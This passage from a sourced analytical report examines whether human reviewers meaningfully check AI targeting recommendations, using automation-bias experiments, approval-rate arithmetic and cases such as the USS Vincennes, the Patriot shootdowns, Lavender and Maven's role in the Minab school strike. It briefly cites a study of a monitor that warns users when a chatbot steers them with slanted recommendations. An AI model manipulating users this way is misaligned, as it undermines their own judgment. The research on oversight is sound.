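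With the software's help, people were right 78.9% of the time on average, well below the 92.3% that the software achieved alone. Removing reviewers like these would raise average accuracy, so the case for keeping them depends on their having something the software lacks, such as a separate source of information or the responsibility to judge whether an attack is justified.

### Time to look and time to reconsider

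Some of the conflict between findings may come from mixing up the time people have to study a case with the time they have to reconsider it after seeing the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and others that separated the two. Giving people less time to study the case did not consistently raise their reliance on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider usually lowered it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, likewise cites research in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's advice.

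A possible explanation is that hurried people tend to keep whatever answer is already in front of them. Someone with two seconds to reconsider an answer they just gave will probably keep it. If the machine's recommendation comes first, the quickest thing to do is accept it. This explanation doesn't fit every result, but if it is right, hurried reviewers may accept bad targeting recommendations, because a decision-support system usually finds and ranks the targets before a person sees them. These reviewers are closer to Swaroop's participants who had the recommendation from the start, whose reliance on bad advice rose most.

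More time doesn't automatically make people better at telling good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the machine's wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. This is only a correlation, and people may have spent longer on the cases they found difficult. Participants with more at stake tended to defer to wrong advice more often, although the difference between the groups was not significant. It would be risky to assume that reviewers will be careful just because lives depend on them.

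### Experts with a countdown

Most of these participants were novices, but Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience. They asked them to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each person judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

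Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for some genetic tests. They counted a judgment as automation bias if the expert, working alone, had been on the correct side of the threshold but in the second round joined the AI on the wrong side. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, as they occurred in 19 of 280 judgments (about 7%) both with and without the countdown.

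The countdown did make the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. These errors were also larger with the countdown, about 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19.

The increase in reliance was statistically significant, but the difference in the size of errors rests on 19 cases in each condition and may be due to chance. Some of the errors may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who judge the same image twice can give different answers. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happened. The study still suggests that counting errors isn't enough, because an expert can be pulled further towards a machine's answer without crossing the threshold for an error more often.

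The more experienced participants in the study relied less on the AI, which is some evidence that experience protects people. The AI also made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, but that average hides harm, because the AI moved them to the wrong side of the threshold 38 times and to the right side only 29 times.

In these experiments, time pressure often makes people rely more on a machine, especially when its advice comes first, but it doesn't always make them accept more of its mistakes. The more consistent finding is that people accept many of those mistakes even when they have time.

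### Why an approval rate cannot reveal ratification

A military that wants to show that its reviewers are deliberating may point out that they reject some recommendations. This proves very little. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer stops 20 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. The reviewer has rejected 65 and approved 93.5%. Very different reviewers could have the same approval rate:

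| Reviewer | Wrong ones stopped, out of 100 | Right ones stopped, out of 900 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only wrong ones | 65 | 0 | 93.5% |
| The reviewer in the example | 20 | 45 | 93.5% |
| Rejects 65 at random | 6 or 7 | 58 or 59 | 93.5% |
| Rejects only right ones | 0 | 65 | 93.5% |

The reviewer in the example does about three times better than chance but still lets through 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations.

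This reviewer approves 95% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones. We can use these rates to estimate how many approvals are ratification, meaning the reviewer would have approved whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Suppose every recommendation had a right version and a wrong version that were otherwise alike. The reviewer would reject the right version in 5% of cases and the wrong version in 20%, and so would reject at least one version in at most 25% of cases and approve both in at least 75%. Ratification therefore accounts for at least 75 of every 95 approvals of right recommendations, or about four in five.

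Some researchers have relied on similarly uninformative rates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. They point out that the rates at which people agree with an AI or switch to its answer don't show whether they were right to do so. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, people relied on an AI more when it explained its predictions, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Someone who saw only the reliance rate might have thought the explanations were helping.

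Decision times are a poor measure of deliberation. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the field, researchers often take a fast decision as a sign of trust and a slow one as a sign of doubt. But in the experiment on explanations, people took much longer when the explanations were extremely persuasive, without becoming meaningfully more accurate. Reviewers could log two minutes on every target without weighing the alternatives.

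### What a military would have to measure

An exercise with planted errors can measure the two conditional rates, but it needs many errors. With only ten, the reviewer in the example would catch none about 11% of the time, and someone rejecting at random would catch at least one about 49% of the time, so the military could easily mistake one for the other. With 100, the reviewer would catch about 20 on average and the person rejecting at random six or seven, so the military would rarely confuse them.

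The errors in the exercise should also be about as rare as they are in real use, since people seem to check less carefully when a machine is usually right. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers must go through 10,000 recommendations to encounter 100 errors, which takes about 167 hours at one minute each. Twenty reviewers could split the work in a little over eight hours each, but the military would then learn about the staff as a whole and very little about any one person.

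Swaroop and colleagues found that people who relied too much on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second half. Only those who relied on it less did better than both the AI and people working alone. If this holds for soldiers, a military could test how much each one relies on AI and use the results to decide who should review targets.

Researchers increasingly ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. They can then calculate two further rates, which Raees and Papangelis call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The first is how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice, and the second is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both rates leave out cases where the person and machine agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person can tell good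 advice from bad.

If operators normally see the recommendation first, asking for their answer before showing it would test them under easier conditions than they face at work. A better design would keep the usual order and randomly give some reviewers the right version of a recommendation and others the wrong version. The difference in their approval rates would show how much the facts affected their decisions.

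To measure omissions, the exercise would also need cases in which the software fails to flag something important, such as a clinic beside a lawful target. To measure the effect of time pressure, the military would have to vary the time limit while keeping the cases equally difficult, which the aircraft test did not do. Its own officers should take part, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

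Combat records can't replace such an exercise because a military seldom learns whether a rejected target was lawful. It therefore can't tell whether its reviewers were rejecting the machine's mistaken recommendations or its correct ones.

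## What happened when real operations left little time for review?

Investigators have sometimes worked out in detail how a particular machine mistake got past human review, though we can't tell from combat records how often reviewers catch such mistakes. We can use their findings to ask how much time there was, what the person deciding could see, and whether a faster operator or a slower machine would have changed the outcome.

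### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's formal investigation, which drew on recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system.

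Fogarty's team found that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds from when he first learned the aircraft might be a threat to when he decided to fire. That is a long time for missile defence, but Rogers was also directing the fight with the gunboats.

The Aegis data correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but Rogers's crew told him it was an F-14 fighter that was descending and gaining speed. The error seems to have begun when an operator picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the crew then unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack they expected, which the report called "scenario fulfillment". The team also thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

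It's not clear that anyone in the crew saw the right figures and rejected them, although the incident is often described as a crew overriding a machine. The large displays in front of Rogers didn't show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a smaller screen and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001) discusses another possibility. The system had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a different aircraft, so someone who looked up the old number would have got accurate information about the wrong plane.

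Captain Rogers would have done no better by reacting faster. He at first intended to fire when the aircraft was twenty nautical miles away, but waited until it was about ten. At the airliner's speed of roughly 380 knots, firing at twenty miles would have killed the passengers about a minute and a half sooner. Augmentation that improved attention might have helped if it had led someone to notice that the aircraft was climbing.

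Rogers's delay didn't save the airliner, because the people reporting to him during it already believed they were tracking an F-14. He needed someone to reread the altitude without that assumption, which would have taken seconds. He could also have asked the nearby frigate USS Sides, whose captain had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating Patriot, a system that defends against aircraft and missiles, trusted its output when it was wrong. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

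The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment didn't answer the battery's query, probably because of a power failure. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture. They saw an approaching track with a hostile label and no friendly reply, just as they would have with a real missile.

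A faster crew would have fired sooner. But the board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which is good evidence that a pause could have saved two lives. The decision to fire may still have been reasonable, since a real missile could have destroyed the crew's radar while they waited. Their training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

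The second shootdown happened even though commanders had introduced something like a pause point. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre explains that commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. When the system displayed a ballistic missile that wasn't there, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. Because the system was in automatic mode, this also allowed it to fire, and it did. If this account is right, the order that ended the pause was meant only as preparation, and nobody decided to fire.

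The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It observed that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software, an arrangement suited to heavy missile attacks. But in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, so most crews would never have seen the system make this mistake. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people tend to check a system less carefully when they haven't seen it fail. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

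### Lavender in Gaza

A Patriot crew has little time for review because a real missile would arrive soon. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent very little time reviewing people whom software had marked as militants, although the officers faced no incoming missile.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's article on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, approving dozens a day, and serving only as a "stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

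According to the article, officers had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A reviewer who checked only the target's sex would catch the women among them but would approve a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone.

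The Israeli army denied this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. In December 2024 it added that such tools had made its human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

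The army's statement confirms that the database exists, but the 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the 10% error rate remain allegations. The Guardian's account, published the same day, doesn't independently confirm them because it was based on the same interviews. The two sides may also be describing different things, since an army can require an independent examination that hurried officers skip, and 20 seconds at one stage doesn't rule out more careful work at another. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of a Washington think tank, strengthened the 20-second claim in retelling it, writing that according to +972, approvals fell to "a few seconds of rubber-stamping".

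If the officer's account is right, augmenting him would only have increased the number of approvals. An officer who needed eight seconds instead of 20 could have approved two and a half times as many names with no better idea of who they were. The time pressure was artificial, since whether someone belongs to Hamas doesn't usually change in ten minutes. A ten-minute pause could have helped if the officer had used it to read the intelligence behind the rating.

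The decision to strike was separate from the decision to mark a man as a target, and the time available for it was different. Abraham's sources described a second system that alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. There was some reason to hurry, because he might soon leave. But the sources also said that the bomb sometimes fell hours later and could kill a family after the man had gone. A new check just before the strike, to confirm that he was still there and who was with him, would have helped more than a longer review that morning.

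### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Military staff plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and recommend munitions. It also uses language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

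American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in about a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, put the first day's total at ten times what the military could have processed before Maven. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

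The official figures on speed are less clear than those on scale. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures presumably describe different parts of the process, but Stanley doesn't define either. Albergotti says Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

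None of these figures measures how long a person spent considering each target, because reviewers can work in parallel and analysts had listed many of the targets long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave no number but told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", which may well be right.

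American officials say people kept control. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes a statement of 11 March by Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directed the campaign. Cooper said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. In the NOTUS article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, similarly said that a human is always in the loop. Both statements could be true even if the human reviewer approved everything.

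CSET also describes an earlier demonstration in which a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. A military could assign some of the other 1,980 people to review targets, though the reduction is usually presented as a way to cut staff. Even a small share of those people could give every target several minutes of attention.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, during a school day. Twenty-five U.S. senators (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Cooper on 13 July that the strike had reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. Other counts range from 156 (O'Connor) to about 180.

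The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separated them by 2016. Air Force Times reports that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so the information that would have saved it was public and easy to find.

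#### What the reviewers could see

The building didn't move, and the United States chose when the war would begin. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, think the base was a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance. It had probably been on a list that the military built over decades and that military lawyers could examine. Normally, people would have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

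That is at least a thousand times as long as the minute the Patriot crew had. But the people doing this final check would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite images with older ones. If something looked wrong, they could ask for computer vision software to compare the images in detail. Albergotti could not establish whether anybody did. The procedure was circular, because reviewers had to notice an anomaly before using the tool best suited to finding one.

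The senators' letter describes more serious failures, though it relies on press reports. In 2019, an analyst reportedly noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Others reportedly reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Later reports alleged that warnings "in the system" had marked the intelligence as dated, and that people ignored them for "expediency". The letter doesn't identify the system, so it's unclear whether the warnings appeared in Maven.

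#### Was AI to blame?

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say missed changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since software can compare more images than analysts can and even an internet search would have found the school.

Much of the other reporting supports the first part of this. According to the New York Times's account of the military's preliminary findings, summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), Central Command officers set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list.

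In 1999, before any of this software existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The embassy had moved a few years earlier, but American databases didn't show its new location. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said afterwards that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce had been "spread thin".

The claim that AI would have done better is more speculative. Software with access to current images and the school's website might have found the mistake, but Maven was available and the mistake still got through. The result would depend on which data the software used and what it was asked to do with them. People may also have made the original error and AI may have made it harder to catch. If Maven ranked the base as a priority from an outdated record, it would have moved an old mistake to the front of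 the queue, and a staff handling a thousand targets would have had less time for each one.

O'Connor mentions media reports that attribute the strike partly to over-reliance on AI, and also to outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Over-reliance might mean that reviewers trusted Maven's recommendation, or only that they assumed data inside an advanced system must be current. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and no public answer has settled the question.

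| Claim | Who supports it | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Unnamed officials describing a preliminary inquiry | Strong, though the Pentagon hasn't confirmed it and President Trump doubts it |
| The targeting data were out of date | The same inquiry, and satellite images of the wall | Strong |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 | Press reports that the senators cite | Reported but unconfirmed |
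| People ignored warnings about old data | Press reports that the senators cite | Alleged |
| Reliance on AI contributed | Media reports that O'Connor mentions | Alleged, and Albergotti's sources disagree |
| Maven selected the school | Nobody with public evidence | Unknown |

Accounts of the site also conflict. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Cooper called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Archived copies of the school's website place it next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Human Rights Watch said in March that nobody had offered evidence of a military target in or near the school grounds. Even if Cooper is right, the attackers had a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify what they were hitting and to weigh the expected harm to the children.

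#### The inquiries

The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school's site, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). By 12 March it had begun a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Investigators also examined the work of the agency that supplies satellite imagery, The New York Times (2026) reported.

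Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes Cooper on 19 May as saying that the inquiry was "coming to an end". But Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American, and in July a Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was continuing. The senators had asked for the full report by 20 July. CNN also reported that month that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings, O'Connor reports.

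In the meantime, witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. This appears to be the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and the commission added Abraham's article on Lavender to its record. The hearing could not replace the Pentagon's findings, which could establish what the reviewers of the Minab target saw and how long they looked.

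### When does waiting help?

A faster operator would almost certainly not have saved the school. Reading the outdated record more quickly, or reading it twice, would have led to the same conclusion. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to get a recent image, search for the site online or investigate a warning.

The Tornado was different because radar was tracking it as it moved, so the crew could have learned more about its path just by waiting. Waiting adds nothing to a database entry unless somebody updates it. Rogers's case lies somewhere in between, because new evidence kept arriving on his ship but reached him through people who had already made up their minds.

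Extra time therefore helps a reviewer only if it brings new information that doesn't depend on the original mistake. Suppose ten records on a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets are badly out of date. A reviewer who sees only the records will probably approve all ten, whether each check takes 20 seconds or ten minutes. A reviewer who spends one minute comparing each record with a recent image, and notices four out of five important changes, would stop eight of them.

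Software could help supply that information if the military ran the image comparison on every fixed target before a person saw it, instead of waiting for someone to become suspicious. This would use the machine's speed to give reviewers evidence to consider, though they would also need the authority to remove a target when the images didn't match the record.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can produce such errors faster, he said. He worries less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the results afterwards, because a military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Lewis added that military AI tools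 usually lack features to prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them.

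## Do enforced pauses improve human judgment?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have learned more by waiting, but they had been trained to act quickly. A pause point makes people wait whether or not they see a reason to. Its benefit depends partly on when it comes, because a reviewer has different things to think about before seeing the machine's advice, after seeing it, and after approving it.

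### Three places for a pause

Suppose software recommends striking a building it has identified as a command post. If the system makes a human reviewer wait before seeing the recommendation, the reviewer can look at the building and form a view without knowing what the software concluded. The aim is to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

The drift-diffusion model gives an idea of how much anchoring might matter. In that model, a reviewer attacks when a running score reaches *a* and refuses when it reaches −*a*. An early recommendation to attack may give the score a head start, so that it begins at *z* instead of zero. If the evidence pushes the score towards attacking at an average speed of *m*, and *s* is the size of the noise, then

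P(attack) = (1 − exp(−2*m*(*a* + *z*)/*s*²)) / (1 − exp(−4*ma*/*s*²)).

In this example, *a* = 1 and *s* = 1, with *m* = 1 for a real command post and *m* = −1 for a civilian building. Without a head start, the reviewer attacks 12% of civilian buildings and wrongly spares 12% of command posts. With a head start of 0.5, the reviewer attacks 36% of civilian buildings and wrongly spares 3% of command posts.

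The head start therefore reduces the total number of errors if more than about 73% of the recommended buildings really are command posts. Good software can easily exceed that threshold, which is one reason people often do better on average when they see the advice first. But a military that thinks killing civilians is worse than missing a target should set a much higher threshold.

Reviewers should use a pause after the software's recommendation to look for reasons it might be wrong. In the model, reviewers stop weighing evidence once their score reaches a threshold, so extra time helps only if something gets them to start again.

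During a pause between approval and firing, the reviewer should mainly check whether anything has changed, such as a family arriving at the building. The pause also gives the reviewer time to reconsider, though people who have just committed to a decision may be reluctant to do so. The experiments below concern advice that people have not yet acted on, so they provide little evidence about pauses after approval.

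### Cognitive forcing

A "cognitive forcing function" is a measure that interrupts quick, habitual reasoning at the moment of decision. Examples from medicine include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. These measures have had mixed results there. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in case scenarios, but training other students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

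*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Online participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but it was wrong a quarter of the time because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates on the plate.

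Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two of the study's designs.

| Choosing which ingredient to remove | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forcing | No AI |
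|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the bad advice.

Forcing also did not make people significantly more accurate overall. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. A rough calculation from that share and the averages implies that, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. The difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing made people somewhat more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. A reviewer of air strikes might reasonably accept that tradeoff, because a commander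 can often come back to a target that was wrongly spared.

The result is weaker evidence for waiting than for cognitive forcing in general, because the main comparison pools the three designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, but this does not establish that a 30-second wait works as well as answering before seeing the AI's recommendation. They also cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they answered first.

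Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A military that asked its reviewers which screen they preferred might therefore choose the one that misled them most.

### Pausing only when trust is high

A forced wait is annoying when the reviewer is already being careful. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried imposing one only on people who seemed to trust the AI too much. Participants answered 30 two-option science questions. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

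Srinivasan and Thomason tested a forced pause on people answering questions with an AI's advice. The AI was right 71% of the time, and people working alone were right 67%. When someone's trust rose above eight, the system showed the AI's next answer but made them wait ten seconds before responding. People given this pause accepted less wrong advice and made more accurate final decisions than those without it. Each group had only 30 people, and the researchers tried the pause only on science questions.

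A ten-second delay before the advice, during which a message said that the AI was thinking, did not help. This delay was meant to stop people with low trust from rejecting good advice. They had already given their own answer, so it could not help them form an independent view. The result therefore does not show that pauses work only after advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason's work with doctors gives some support to selective pauses. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Giving them reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance when trust was high. In a version of the science test with an overconfident AI, people who saw such reasons every time did worse when their trust was high than people who never saw them.

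A targeting staff would find this system hard to copy. The participants learned the right answer after every question, so they could adjust their trust in the AI, but reviewers of strikes often don't learn whether they were right. The system also relied on people to report their own trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from how people used the AI but couldn't do so accurately. Workload sensors might also trigger a pause, but a reviewer can trust a machine too much without being overloaded.

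### Asking a question instead of running a clock

A system can also make people do something before they proceed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared such methods in an experiment with 214 people doing writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another considered how the result would change if the AI altered a key step, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

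Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Answering both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a method by its popularity. Writing a report is very different from approving a strike, but when a strike goes wrong, the cause is often a false assumption. Having to state an assumption such as "this building is still part of the base" at least gives the reviewer a specific claim to check.

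*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. Three methods of forcing people to think harder all failed to reduce the effect of the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a program that watches a chatbot and warns users when it may be manipulating them. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation. Without the program, they followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. Simple warnings at the relevant moment reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other rate.

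With 30 people in each group, it is hard to tell whether requiring a reply helped a little, did nothing or got in the way. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that composing a reply may use up attention that people need to examine the advice. If so, a form that makes an officer type a justification for every target could be worse than a short, well-timed warning.

Changing what the machine displays may help more than making people wait. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged something about the case without recommending anything, their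 decisions stayed unbiased. Targeting software could similarly show that six vehicles have arrived at a building since Monday and let the reviewer decide what that means. This would help only if the reviewer's unaided judgment was already good, as the participants' was.

### Why pauses work in some tasks and not in others

The results probably conflict partly because some tasks give people more to check. In the meal experiment, the photograph stayed on the screen, so people could notice the pasta that the AI had missed while they waited. The people judging psychiatric risk could not look up whether a patient would become violent. They may also have been unable to tell from a single case that the AI was biased, since bias is a pattern across many cases.

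The effort required for checking also matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. Comparing two satellite images of a building is fairly easy, but working out why software has linked a man's phone records to an armed group may take longer than the original investigation. A reviewer can do little of that work in a pause of ten seconds, or even ten minutes.

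How people use the time also matters. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that participants would form a hypothesis during the 30-second wait and then test the AI's advice against it. But the researchers measured participants' answers and opinions, not what they did while waiting, and participants could have met the requirement without thinking about the task.

People who enjoy effortful thinking seem to benefit more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised how often they got the whole replacement right from 2% to 11%. For others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier question of which ingredient to remove. A military could select for this trait, though the evidence for doing so is thin.

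Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest that people fall back on a machine's answer when a task demands more than their time and mental capacity allow. A pause gives them more time but doesn't help a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know what to look for. Wanting to get it right doesn't guarantee that people use the time well either. In *Raising the Stakes*, people with more at stake took longer but seem to have been no better at rejecting wrong advice.

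Finally, people get used to delays. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, too short to show how people respond to a delay they have faced many hundreds of times. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people tune out repeated warnings, and that changing a warning's appearance slows this down. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded messages far less when these did not interrupt another task. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of how people use language models in decisions, mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians and work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

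Unlike shoppers, soldiers can't simply stop using a system they dislike. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says professionals in high-stakes fields may also be more willing to put up with friction. But reviewers who resent a pause can still defeat it by waiting until it ends and then approving whatever is on the screen.

### Tactical patience

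Armed forces had reasons to slow down long before they had AI. They use the term "tactical patience" for deliberately holding back to learn more or improve their options. In a 2023 post for the Red Cross, Stewart and Hinds, its military and legal advisers, argue that a slower tempo protects civilians because it lets commanders see more, understand more and develop more options.

Getting more information often means waiting for events to happen. Before attacking a place, some militaries study the "pattern of life" around it, meaning who comes and goes and when. Software can process the video faster, but it can't shorten the wait for a family to come home from school and work. Old footage may not help if the situation has changed, as it had in Kabul after the Taliban took over in August 2021.

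Stewart and Hinds argue against the claim that AI will give commanders more time for patience by speeding up the earlier steps. They say people come to understand a situation partly by working through those steps themselves. An officer who receives a finished plan has more time to consider it but may know less about why the planners, or the software, rejected the alternatives. Their argument seems right for complicated operations but is less convincing for clerical work such as converting coordinates, which teaches an officer very little about who is in a building.

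Extra time can also create options. Another unit might get into position to capture a person whose house would otherwise be bombed, or the attacker might warn the residents and give them time to leave. A pause can therefore save lives even when the software has identified the target correctly.

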